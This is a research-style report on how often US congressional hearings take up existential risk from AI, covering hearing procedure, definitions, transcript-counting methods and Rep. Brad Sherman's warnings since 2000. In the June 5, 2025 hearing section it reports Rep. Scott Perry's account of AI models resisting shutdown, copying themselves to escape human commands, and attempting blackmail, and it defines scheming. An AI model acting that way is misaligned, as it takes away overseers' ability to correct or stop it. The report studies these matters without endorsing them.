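# Existential risk from advanced AI in the US Congress: how often hearings take it up and why

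## What a congressional hearing is and what counts as talk of existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers and company leaders treat it as a serious danger. Others consider it remote, or too speculative to guide policy. Members of the United States Congress hear both views, often in committee hearings, which are formal, recorded sessions where invited witnesses testify and members question them. Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and each divides its work among committees and subcommittees. A chair from the majority party runs each committee or subcommittee, and a ranking member leads the minority's side.

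Committees hold hearings to collect information, but also to publicize a problem or build support for a proposal, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a 2006 guide by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. How much a committee talks about extinction therefore depends on more than how worried its members are, and is in large part decided before the hearing begins.

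### How a subject gets into a hearing, or stays out

In the Senate, staff write the chair a memo on the need for a hearing, its scope, possible witnesses and "political considerations", and then need the chair's approval, according to a checklist in the service's series *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Any House member may try to persuade a committee to take up a subject, but the chair generally controls the schedule. Committees receive dozens or even hundreds of proposals to examine, so a chair with no interest in extinction can keep it off the schedule by filling the available days with other subjects, without having to oppose it.

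The chair also decides how to describe the subject. House rules normally require a week's public notice of a hearing's date, place and subject, and the official record preserves a short statement of purpose. For example, an entry in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing "to examine AI-generated deepfakes". The description can limit what people say later, because a House committee can refuse testimony or questions that stray from the announced subject. A broad title allows a wider range of testimony and questions. On September 17, 2025, a House subcommittee on technology held a hearing on the broad subject of the future of AI. Readers can follow the subject of AI danger through each stage in the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025).

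Witnesses can testify only if invited, and *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, describes the chair as the gatekeeper for invitations. Committees generally try to represent a range of views but may invite only people who hold a particular view, according to the guide to arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Both chambers give the minority a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day, but minorities rarely use it. In the House, the right is a fallback if negotiations over witnesses fail. It is limited because the majority still sets the date and the committee alone decides what testimony is pertinent, according to the service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). The minority usually negotiates a modest share of the witnesses. Some House committees gave it a third of the slots and others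 gave it one slot per panel, according to *Committee Hearings* (2011), a House Committee on Rules training sheet for members.

The September 2025 panel had three witnesses. Kinsey Fabrizio led a trade association for consumer technology companies, Samuel Hammond was chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution was the minority's witness. Only Hammond built his opening statement around AI systems that might outperform people and help design their own successors. If the majority had chosen a different economist, the transcript might contain almost nothing on the subject.

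Who testifies also depends on whether the committee is considering a specific bill. Ban and her colleagues studied 74,082 hearings held from 1960 to 2018 and found that committees invite witnesses from think tanks, universities and government at higher rates when they are exploring an issue without a specific bill. When they have a bill, they invite more unions, trade associations and membership groups. If AI hearings follow the same pattern, researchers with long-term concerns are more likely to testify at exploratory hearings.

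Witnesses then file written testimony, at least a day ahead in the Senate and often 24 to 48 hours ahead in the House. Staff use it to draft questions. Senate committees seldom limit its length, but witnesses often have about five minutes to speak, so a warning can fill pages of a written statement and never be spoken at the hearing. The warning may also be missing from the transcript. For example, the printed record of the September 2025 hearing contains only the oral statements and refers readers to a separate House website for the written ones.

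The chair and ranking member gave opening statements, and neither mentioned extinction. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the subcommittee, spoke about the race for leadership in AI and the technology's uses in medicine and farming. She added that some experts expected human-level AI within a few years and others thought it was decades away. Shontel Brown, the ranking Democrat, talked about jobs, fraud, inequality and Chinese competition.

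Members then ask questions in short timed turns. House rules guarantee each member five minutes with each witness, though at this hearing members got five minutes for the whole panel. Staff often supply the questions. The 2011 training sheet also encouraged members to get questions from interest groups or a friendly witness, but warned that the other party might accuse them of being "scripted by lobbyists". An unplanned subject can enter most easily during questioning, since a member needs no one's permission to raise it within the hearing's scope. But other subjects can also use up a member's time. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had met unemployed IT graduates at a job fair in his district, spent both of his turns on job losses.

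Mace's own turn shows how briefly a hearing can touch on the danger. She asked Hammond what his biggest concern was once AI could build its own successors. He answered that people might lose control, either over the AI systems themselves or because powerful capabilities would spread faster than institutions could adapt. Mace treated this as a question about hacking, first of power grids and then of medical records, and ran out of time. She spent most of her five minutes in the second round on computer chips and China.

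After the hearing, members of this subcommittee had five legislative days to submit further written questions, which the committee would forward to the witnesses. Brown sent some to Turner Lee. The published transcript lists these questions as a document that may be available on request, but doesn't print them or any replies. A Senate committee must post a transcript or recording of an open session within 21 business days, according to the service's guide to testimony, also part of *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). House committees usually publish their transcripts but are not strictly required to.

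### Sessions that leave a different record, or none

Members also learn about AI outside hearings, for example at roundtables, where they talk more freely with invited experts. According to the 2006 House guide, such sessions may not count as formal hearings. On April 16, 2026, another House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, and urged the government to fund safety research seriously. The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reproduces a news account of the exchange. A count limited to printed hearing transcripts would miss Crane's question, which is one of the plainest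 about extinction that a member has put to a panel.

Committees can also close a hearing. In the House, this requires a recorded vote and a specific reason, such as danger to national security, and releasing the testimony requires another majority vote. Senate committees must normally keep a transcript even of a closed session, but the 21-day posting rule does not apply to it. Closed forums are not hearings. The best-known examples are the AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer convened in 2023, and their public record consists of what organizers and participants chose to release. A private briefing in a member's office may leave no record.

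Members of one party, or a single member, can invite speakers and hold a public session that looks like a hearing but lacks a committee's authority. The transcription company Rev lists one such session as "ICE Whistleblower Hearing" on its *Congressional Testimony Transcripts* page, though the entry's description calls it a public forum held by congressional Democrats. Anyone who collects hearings by title alone will include some of these sessions.

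### What speakers mean by the terms

In December 2022, Congress enacted a section of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title that defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Writers on AI commonly use the term more widely, to include a future in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. The same section defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" broadly enough to include the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, so a speaker who calls something an existential threat may mean a disaster far short of extinction. Turner Lee used the phrase to express doubt at the September 2025 hearing, where she said that people like her were far more skeptical of human-level AI and of "the existential threats for the foreseeable future".

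Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death or very large damage that falls short of extinction, for example from an engineered pandemic. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, use the term in a July 2026 bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The bill weighs the expected benefits of an advanced AI model against its "level of catastrophic risk". A member of Congress can discuss AI-assisted bioweapons in detail as a catastrophic risk without ever asking whether humanity would survive.

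Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The resulting harm could be a contained accident or something much worse. Answering Mace, Hammond stretched the phrase to cover institutions overwhelmed by the spread of AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, list a "loss-of-control scenario" first among the incidents in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, ahead of weaponization by a foreign adversary and threats to infrastructure.

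Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. AGI is a capability, and speakers express hopes about it as readily as fears. Mace said in her opening statement that it might be a few years or many decades away. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, used the term in a bill on military organization, *S. 2604* (2025), which would have the Secretary of Defense set up a steering committee on AGI.

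Superintelligence means an AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. At the September 2025 hearing, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked how it might help solve the country's energy problem. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a definition that includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity".

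### Levels of attention

Because the same words carry such different meanings, counting them is a poor guide on its own. It is more useful to look at what happened after somebody raised the subject. In a passing mention, a speaker names existential risk and nobody takes it up. Turner Lee's remark was a passing mention because no member asked her about those threats or why she doubted them.

In a substantive exchange, a member asks about existential risk or loss of control and a witness answers on that point. The exchange between Mace and Hammond is a borderline case. She asked an open question about the dangers of AI that builds AI, and he raised loss of control himself. A strict reader might therefore exclude the exchange, but a more generous one would count it because her question concerned the development that he thought could end in loss of control. Later in the same hearing, Eric Burlison,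 a Missouri Republican, asked how anyone could give an AI values when people cannot agree on their own. Hammond called this an unsolved problem and said the difficulty was getting autonomous systems to follow human values reliably. This exchange also bears on control, although neither man used the phrase "loss of control".

A dedicated hearing is one whose title or stated purpose is specifically about existential risk from advanced AI. The September 2025 session does not qualify, despite what Hammond said in it. The Senate hearing on deepfakes does not qualify either, because it was about a different harm.

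The word "existential" occurs once in the September 2025 transcript, when Turner Lee expresses doubt, and "extinction" does not occur at all. A simple search for these words would find her remark but miss both of Hammond's answers. Anyone counting transcripts has to account for this weakness.

The attention members give to existential risk also may not reflect their beliefs about it. Crane's question in April 2026 is evidence that he thought human destruction was worth asking about in front of colleagues and industry executives, but it is little evidence of how likely he considered it. Staff or an outside group may have written a member's question, and a member who is privately convinced of the danger may spend five minutes asking about jobs because constituents are losing them.

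Legislation is even less direct evidence of what hearings discuss. House committees act on only a minority of the bills they receive, so a bill can signal concern without advancing. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. A bill-tracking page, PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no step beyond that referral. Laws can also precede debate. The 2022 statute that defines existential risk requires a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk and a report every ten years. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", but they do not name AI.

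## Counts from transcripts: how often the subject comes up

How often congressional hearings take up existential risk depends on what counts as taking it up. In three House hearings from 2025, a search for "existential" or "extinction" finds matches in two. Nobody discusses existential risk in one of those two, and the hearing with no match contains the most pointed questions about loss of control. Three hearings chosen by hand cannot give a rate for Congress, but they show that a larger keyword count could include irrelevant hearings and miss relevant ones.

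### The records a count can use

The Government Publishing Office posts hearing transcripts on its website, GovInfo, where anyone can search the full text. The collection holds roughly 46,000 hearings, according to *GovInfo Congressional Hearings*, a technical blog post by AI Analytics that gives no source for the figure.

Researchers can analyze transcripts in bulk with the Congress Committee Hearing Dataset (CoCoHD). *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes records of 32,697 hearings that 86 committees held between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them. Even the lower of the paper's two averages for transcript length, about 33,000 words, implies more than a billion words in all, so any full count has to start with a computer search.

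Much of the team's work was cleaning the data. GovInfo's committee names contain typos, and the same committee can appear both as "Oversight and Government Reform" and as "Government Reform and Oversight". The team matched each variant to a standard name and identified the subcommittee for 17,507 hearings. The subcommittee labels help in studying AI, since subcommittees hold many of the hearings on it. About 19,600 of the transcripts are from the House and about 12,300 are from the Senate, so raw totals will be higher for the House even if senators raise a subject just as often per hearing.

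The dataset ends about 14 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it misses most of the period in which members have talked about advanced AI. This is its biggest limitation for counting mentions of existential risk.

The dataset also has gaps. Hiray and colleagues could get no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022, because video records took priority during the pandemic. They got only a limited number for 2023. That committee handles a large share of the House's work on AI. Even if its members had often warned of extinction in 2023, a search of the dataset might find almost none of those warnings.

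Counts for more recent years have a similar problem, because a transcript can take months or years to reach GovInfo. A count of 2026 hearings made in December 2026 will be lower than the same count made in 2028, and a researcher could mistake the backlog for a loss of interest. A study of trends also needs the date the committee met rather than the date the transcript was published. The sample program from AI Analytics selects hearings by the date GovInfo issued them, so it can count a hearing from late 2022 under 2023.

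Written testimony may be missing from the searchable text even after publication, as it is for the September 17, 2025 hearing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025) is the record of a June 4, 2025 hearing on AI in communications. Its table of contents lists written statements from all four witnesses and their answers to members' follow-up questions. In the text version, a note about unavailable graphics replaces these documents, so a word search cannot find them.

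Neither CoCoHD nor the AI Analytics blog post gives a figure for how often existential risk comes up. Hiray and colleagues demonstrated the CoCoHD dataset on energy policy. The blog post includes code that searches the transcripts of the 2023–2024 Congress for "artificial intelligence", but not the results.

### Making the count

A researcher first has to decide which hearings are about AI. The simplest way is to go by titles, which is roughly how a web calendar called *Hearings* does it. It lists committee meetings from March 2025 to May 2026 that have AI in the title or the committee's name, with a notice that its coverage is partial.

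Judging by the titles displayed, only about 25 of the calendar's 40 entries are plainly about AI. One House Judiciary subcommittee has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, so the calendar includes that subcommittee's hearings on the stone slab industry and on adding seats to the Supreme Court. It also includes business meetings, where members consider bills instead of hearing witnesses, including one whose agenda begins with a bill to make daylight saving time permanent.

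These false entries can change the share of meetings that appear to cover existential risk. If members had discussed it at five of the meetings, that would be 20% of the 25 AI entries but only 12.5% of the full list. The calendar also omits some AI hearings, including House hearings on June 5 and June 25, 2025.

Even so, the titles give a rough idea of what committees chose to examine. Six of the 25 hearings belong to a House series on preparing American workers and schools for AI, and four concern China. No title mentions extinction, loss of control or superintelligence. The closest is a December 2025 hearing on AI and biosecurity, which involves catastrophic risk. Judging by title alone, none of the hearings was dedicated to existential risk, though a committee can make that the stated purpose of a hearing with a more general title.

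The alternative is to search the full text for "artificial intelligence" and keep every hearing where the phrase appears at least, say, ten times. This would catch a warning at a defense budget hearing that a title search would miss. It would also include hearings where AI was a side issue, which would probably lower the share that mention existential risk. Neither method is wrong, but percentages from one can't be compared with percentages from the other.

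The next step is to choose the words to search for. A short list, such as "existential" and "extinction", misses warnings in other language, but a long one brings in irrelevant passages, as the energy study by Hiray and colleagues illustrates. They started with "fossil", "fuel", "renewable" and "energy" and used software that finds related words to expand the list to 100. Keeping only sentences that contained a listed word cut the Energy and Commerce Committee's hearings from more than two million sentences to about 160,000. They then read 1,000 of these, chosen at random with 50 for each year from 2001 to 2020, and found that 291 were irrelevant to energy policy.

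A keyword list for existential risk could easily do worse, because its words have so many other uses. Speakers may call China an existential threat to the United States, or AI an existential threat to newspapers. The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the transcript of the June 5 hearing, contains several false matches. Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, uses "catastrophic" when asking about fraud in pandemic spending. The security expert Bruce Schneier says "AGI" by mistake while talking about universal basic income (UBI). A search for "blackmail" finds one member's account of an AI model threatening the people in charge of it, but also another member's fear that criminals could exploit leaked personal data.

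Someone therefore has to read every match in context to remove false matches, but this doesn't recover the warnings that the search missed. One remedy is to read a random selection of transcripts in full, note how speakers describe the danger, add those phrases to the list and search again. The June 5 hearing would add "shutdown commands" and "scheming", a term for an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals. The selection has to be random because researchers who read only the transcripts that already matched will keep finding the vocabulary they started with.

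Finally, readers assign each hearing a level: a passing mention, a substantive exchange or a dedicated hearing. Ideally two people do this separately and a third settles their disagreements, as Hiray and colleagues did with their energy sentences. The readers also need to remove any unofficial forums that a transcription service has listed as hearings.

Attributing words to speakers introduces more errors. The June 5 transcript twice spells Schneier's name "Scheiner". It also has Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, urging America to spread its technology ahead of China's and, moments later, calling the arms race with China "an overblown metaphor". Schneier was the only witness who had not yet answered, so the second remark is probably his. An automated tally of witnesses' views would credit it to Thierer.

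### A worked example from 2025

The June 4 and June 5 hearings and the September 17 hearing on the future of AI are enough to try the method by hand. A fourth House hearing, on June 25, where members asked witnesses directly about loss of control, is used only in the comparison of levels. The June 5 count stops after the questions from William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, about four-fifths of the way through the transcript. Here is who used each term.

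| Term | June 4 | June 5 | September 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential" | Guthrie, once | Nobody | Turner Lee, once |
| "Extinction" | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| "Loss of control" or a variant | Nobody | Schneier, once | Hammond |

The June 4 match comes from Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee. He said the committee had already held a hearing on the "existential opportunities and risks" of AI. Since he applied "existential" to opportunities as well as risks, he most likely meant that both were very large. He was also describing a different hearing. Counting his remark as a passing mention would be generous and hard to defend.

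None of the 25 members who questioned the witnesses that day brought up extinction or loss of control. They asked about broadband, robocalls, energy for data centers and a House proposal to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, told the panel that AI was fascinating but "quite honestly, scary". He had mentioned the need to balance innovation with responsibility, but did not say what scared him.

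One exchange that day did bear on how unusual the dangers of AI are. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, asked Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University why he called AI a "normal technology". Ramzanali replied that AI was powerful but that Congress could regulate it with existing tools. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control would probably disagree. Ordinary search terms would miss this exchange, along with many of the arguments from people who doubt the danger.

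On June 5, Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, spent most of his turn on safety tests of AI models. He said that models had ignored commands to shut down and had copied themselves elsewhere to escape human commands, and that an Anthropic model had tried to blackmail people it believed were about to switch it off. Perry wanted the United States to win the AI race, but he thought it dangerous for Congress to encourage the use of such systems in nuclear security while these problems remained.

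Linda Miller, the founder of a fraud-detection company, called this "a real concern" and recommended the responsible AI frameworks from the Government Accountability Office and others. Perry asked whether those frameworks were adequate. She said that with a careful rollout, agencies would at least take his concerns into consideration. Perry said he wanted more than consideration "before we hand this thing the nuclear codes", and entered a report on scheming by AI models into the record.

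Perry asked about loss of control and Miller answered substantively, but their exchange contains none of the three terms in the table. The only match on June 5 came in the next member's turn, when Schneier said that government should get the benefits of AI "without losing control" and credited Perry with raising the point. A search that included "losing control" would have led a reader close enough to find the exchange, but only because Schneier referred back to it.

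The exchange also took up very little of the hearing. Perry was one of 25 members who took a turn in the part counted, and many of the others used theirs to discuss Elon Musk's cost-cutting team and its handling of personal data, or how the government buys software. Before any witness spoke, the committee voted 21 to 19 to block a Democratic motion to subpoena Musk. Counting by hearing gives Perry's five minutes the same weight as three hours on the subject.

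At the September 17 hearing, Nicol Turner Lee mentioned existential risk in passing. There was also a borderline case, an exchange with Nancy Mace in which Samuel Hammond was the one who raised loss of control.

The next table applies six tests to the same three hearings, from a bare word search to a dedicated hearing.

| What counts as a mention | June 4 | June 5 | September 17 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
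| The text contains "existential" or "extinction" | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| A speaker clearly names existential threats from AI | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| A member and a witness discuss existential risk or loss of control, read generously | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| The same, but the member must raise the subject | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| A member and a witness discuss extinction by name | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
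| Existential risk is the hearing's title or stated purpose | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |

The word search and the generous reading both produce two out of three, but the search made two errors. It counted June 4, where nobody discussed the danger, and missed June 5, where Perry discussed it at length. These errors cancel out in this sample, but they probably would not in a larger one, and no one could tell whether the total was too high or too low without reading the transcripts.

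Adding the June 25 hearing raises the generous count of exchanges to three of four and the stricter count to two of four. It does not add a dedicated hearing, because a select committee on competition with China called that session to discuss the AI race.

These fractions do not estimate how often Congress discusses existential risk. All four hearings took place in the House within about four months, and people looking for talk of AI danger are more likely to pick hearings that contain it. The sample also leans toward the Oversight Committee, which held the June 5 session and one of whose subcommittees held the September 17 hearing. Mace presided over most of the first and chaired the second. When a fraction is based on only three hearings, a different judgment about one of them changes the result by 33 percentage points.

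A proper estimate would need a random sample from a complete list of AI hearings in both chambers. If readers coded 100 sampled hearings and found a substantive exchange in half, the margin of sampling error would be about ten percentage points either way. Coding that many hearings is manageable, though at the average length in CoCoHD they would total more than three million words. Gaps in publication would remain, because the sample could include only hearings with a transcript or recording.

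### Attention compared with laws

Besides talk in hearings, the laws that Congress passes are a measure of its attention. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), examines 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025. AGORA is ETO's collection of AI laws and policies. Most of the 147 enactments come from the annual defense authorization acts. Many are individual sections of larger acts, so a single defense bill can supply several.

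ETO labeled each enactment by what it does and by the risks or harms it addresses. The most common approaches were ordering a study, assessing AI systems, funding research or training, convening people, and calling for further rules and guidelines. Few enactments set performance requirements for AI systems. More enactments used approaches such as funding and convening than mentioned any risk or harm. ETO cautiously suggests that Congress has been more interested in harnessing AI than in dealing with its downsides.

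The enactments that address risk mostly concern ordinary failures and attacks. Security, often meaning protection against hackers, was the most common category, followed by reliability and then safety. The safety category covers harm to life, health, property or the environment, and includes both military systems that must work without GPS and a review of defenses against AI-enabled biological attacks. That review concerns a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, but a reader couldn't tell this from the safety label alone. ETO's discussion of the main risks and harms does not mention extinction or loss of control. The nearest example is guidance on human oversight of AI systems, which ETO classes under harm to health or safety.

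Perry's questions on June 5 thus went well beyond what the laws Congress had passed by then usually covered. Those enactments can't be used to judge whether hearings on loss of control lead to laws, because they end in March 2025, before any of the hearings in the sample. Most of the 147 also come from defense bills, so they reflect the priorities of the Armed Services Committees more than those of the committees that held the June 4 and June 5 hearings.

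A collection of AI laws can miss a relevant law, just as a word list can miss a warning. The 2022 statute on existential risk falls within the period ETO examined, but a search for AI laws could easily miss it because it does not name AI.

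## Early documents: warnings about machine intelligence before 2023

On May 17, 2000, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, warned the House about machines more intelligent than people. He raised the subject near the end of an evening speech on trade with China and the World Bank. As far as he knew, nobody had ever addressed it, and his staff had told him that he would be the only one talking about it and would "look weird". He called it "engineered intelligence", meaning minds that genetic engineers or computer engineers might create, and ranked it with nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation as a threat to humankind.

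Sherman has often said that people may soon share the planet with a species more intelligent than their own. He had already raised the idea in his 2000 speech (Congressional Record, 2000), when he asked whether people wanted science to produce a species that "Darwin might think is superior to our own". He was asking about genetic engineering, but he added that silicon chips might surpass humans first, and that much smarter machines "may or may not regard us as their appropriate peers or masters". He wanted a national commission to study the problem early, because Albert Einstein's 1939 warning about nuclear weapons had given the country only a few years to think.

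When Sherman finished, the House went into recess. He raised the subject again on June 6, joking that Washington's tradition was to create a commission when it didn't know what to do. He also said that the danger might not arrive in the lifetime of "those of us who have lost our hair", according to the Congressional Record for that day. The next member to speak talked about illegal drugs. The levels of attention used for hearings don't apply to either speech, since a floor speech has no witnesses and no colleague has to reply.

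### The nanotechnology hearing of 2003

Sherman first questioned experts about his warning in April 2003, at a House Science Committee hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. The committee was considering a bill to fund the field. The hearing transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), includes a staff memo that cites an article by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had written that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". The staff noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's claim as science fiction.

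In his opening statement, the committee's chair, New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert, brought up "gray goo," a scenario in which tiny robots copy themselves without limit and consume the world. He called it the most extravagant fear about nanotechnology and said he did not share it.

The first witness was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* Sherman had mentioned in June 2000 while admitting he hadn't read it. In his spoken statement, Kurzweil talked about medicine, pollution and the danger of self-replicating devices. His predictions about machine intelligence were in a much longer written statement, where he forecast that nonbiological intelligence would vastly exceed biological intelligence well before the middle of the century. He also described Joy's worry about robots smarter than people, and asked who could say such robots would stay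 "reliably friendly to mere humans".

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that self-replicating technologies were dangerous but opposed Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He preferred narrow prohibitions and much more spending on defenses, and pointed out that defenders had kept computer viruses from becoming more than a nuisance. Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objected that computer viruses stay inside computer systems, whereas nanotechnology could enter human bodies and the environment.

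Boehlert asked all four witnesses for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology, and none of them mentioned machines that surpass people. Kurzweil named self-replication, and Winner named irreversible harm. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, was more worried about the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment. She said that because money was limited, research should go to these near-term problems. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology's long-term effects, wanted experts to settle whether molecular machines were feasible.

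Sherman raised that subject himself. He said he had hours of material and only five minutes, and he spent most of that time on his own remarks, wondering whether the next intelligence would be humanity's offspring or its competitor. When his time ran out, he asked each witness how many years it would take for nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's. He advised them to pick a number too far off for anyone to hold them to, "because we will forget your answer in less than a decade".

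Kurzweil answered 26 years, or 2029, Colvin said 45, and Peterson said 25 to 30 and was surprised that anyone had asked. Winner said, "I hope never", and questioned why the public should pay to create "a successor species to the human being". Kurzweil replied that the technology would enhance the human species, not replace it. He considered a machine intelligence that grew out of human civilization to be human, even if it surpassed people. Winner thought most of the world's six billion people might want a say in the matter.

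The exchange between Sherman and Winner counts as substantive if the term is read loosely. Sherman asked about timing, but he had just raised the possibility of a competitor to humanity, and Winner objected to creating one. It would not count if the definition required a direct question about extinction or loss of control. The hearing's stated purpose was to examine nanotechnology's effects on society and consider the bill, so it was not dedicated to existential risk as a whole.

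The next member to ask questions, Gil Gutknecht, a Minnesota Republican, asked why companies had done so badly at persuading consumers to accept genetically modified food. Later Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, asked Colvin whether nanotechnology researchers were trying to create a successor to humanity, since such talk would scare people. She agreed with Kurzweil that people would absorb the new intelligence into themselves, but said the matter was too distant to study accurately. She then returned to the health effects of particles, which scientists could investigate right away. Even with a sympathetic member and a panel willing to discuss the long term, the hearing divided its attention between superhuman intelligence and a problem that already had a research program.

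### What Congress did with the warning

A few weeks later, Sherman and Bell asked the committee to reserve 5 percent of the bill's research money for studying the social and ethical effects of nanotechnology. The Human Genome Project had set aside a similar share. Sherman argued that the technology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear weapons". The committee voted the proposal down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). The vote is weak evidence of what members thought about machine intelligence. The money would have covered all social and ethical questions about nanotechnology, and members could have opposed it simply to protect the budget for laboratory research.

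The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, directs the federal nanotechnology program to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also suggests citizens' panels, which Winner had recommended at the hearing. Congress had therefore mentioned superhuman AI in a statute almost two decades before it defined existential risk in one. But the instruction was for a nanotechnology program, so committees that later worked on AI probably had little reason to return to it.

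In March 2007, another group in Congress, the Joint Economic Committee, published *Nanotechnology*, a study from the office of its ranking member, Jim Saxton, a New Jersey Republican. Joseph V. Kennedy, a senior economist, apparently wrote it, according to the Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology*. The study described a possible "singularity" after 2020, when intelligent machines might begin making discoveries too complex for people. It also predicted dramatic breakthroughs in fields including computing and robotics, along with "wrenching changes in existing markets and institutions".

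The study was nevertheless favorable to nanotechnology and to the federal program that funded it. The legal blog Technology Law Source reported in *Congressional Paper Supports NNI* (2007) that the paper "disposes of existential concerns such as 'grey goo'". A staff paper has no witnesses, so no member questioned Kennedy about the singularity in the study, and it can't be placed at any of the three levels, even though its forecast about machines went further than most of what witnesses had said in 2003.

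### A chair who believed the warning

By 2008 the Democrats controlled the House, and Sherman chaired a Foreign Affairs subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade, so he could call his own hearings. On June 19 he held one on the use of genetics to modify people. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008), he told members that science could create super-soldiers, super-intelligence and super-animals. He added that super-computers were "just outside the scope of today's hearings".

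His written statement was broader. He called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons" and described a feedback loop in which intelligent computers would help build even more intelligent ones. He wrote that the last time a higher intelligence appeared on Earth, modern humans met the Neanderthals, and "it did not work out so well for the Neanderthals". He had the 2000 speech reprinted in the appendix.

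The opening statements mention machine intelligence only in passing. The ranking member, Ed Royce, a California Republican, took the hearing's official subject seriously, but he discussed genetic engineering and said nothing about computers. This focus on genetics may reflect the subcommittee's role in arms control. Sherman and Royce could compare genetic enhancement to nuclear weapons and discuss a treaty like the one against nuclear proliferation. It would have been harder to say what the subcommittee should do about an intelligent computer that nobody had yet built.

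Sherman believed in the danger and, as chair, controlled the schedule, but he was asking his colleagues for time that their voters were not demanding. He acknowledged that no one at a town hall had asked a member whether Congress was spending enough time on the subject. He had feared that "just one bald guy" would turn up on his side of the table. He also said that mockery was the easiest response to the subject, and asked anyone who disagreed with him to argue seriously instead.

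### The same statement, years later

The best-known version of Sherman's warning is his prediction that people alive today will meet "new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own". *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), posted on his House website, contains the prediction in the text of a keynote he gave at a healthcare conference in December 2007. He updated the text in October 2013, so he may not have used those exact words in 2007, but the idea dates back at least to the speech of May 2000.

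In the keynote, Sherman cited the 2003 hearing as evidence that experts expected computers to exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, and called this a consensus. In the transcript, however, only two of the four witnesses gave an answer close to 25 years. One said 45, and one hoped it would never happen.

By the late 2010s, Congress was holding hearings specifically on AI. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in November 2016, and two House Science subcommittees held a joint hearing on AI in June 2018. Greg Brockman testified at both. He had co-founded OpenAI, whose stated goal was to build AGI. Members interested in machines that might match or surpass people therefore no longer had to approach the subject through nanotechnology or genetics.

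Yet *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman's (2019) statement to the House Science Committee that May, repeated the keynote almost word for word. Its evidence from Congress was still the 2003 hearing, by then 16 years old. The statement did include a practical proposal, which Sherman said he had already made to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. He wanted the agency to design computers that were as useful as possible but had no self-awareness, or at least no "ambition", his word for a survival instinct combined with a desire to affect the world. He wrote that a washing machine doesn't care if someone turns it off, but his pet mouse does. His concern is close to what researchers now call loss of control, though he thought the risk was greater with engineered animals, because evolution had already given them a will to survive.

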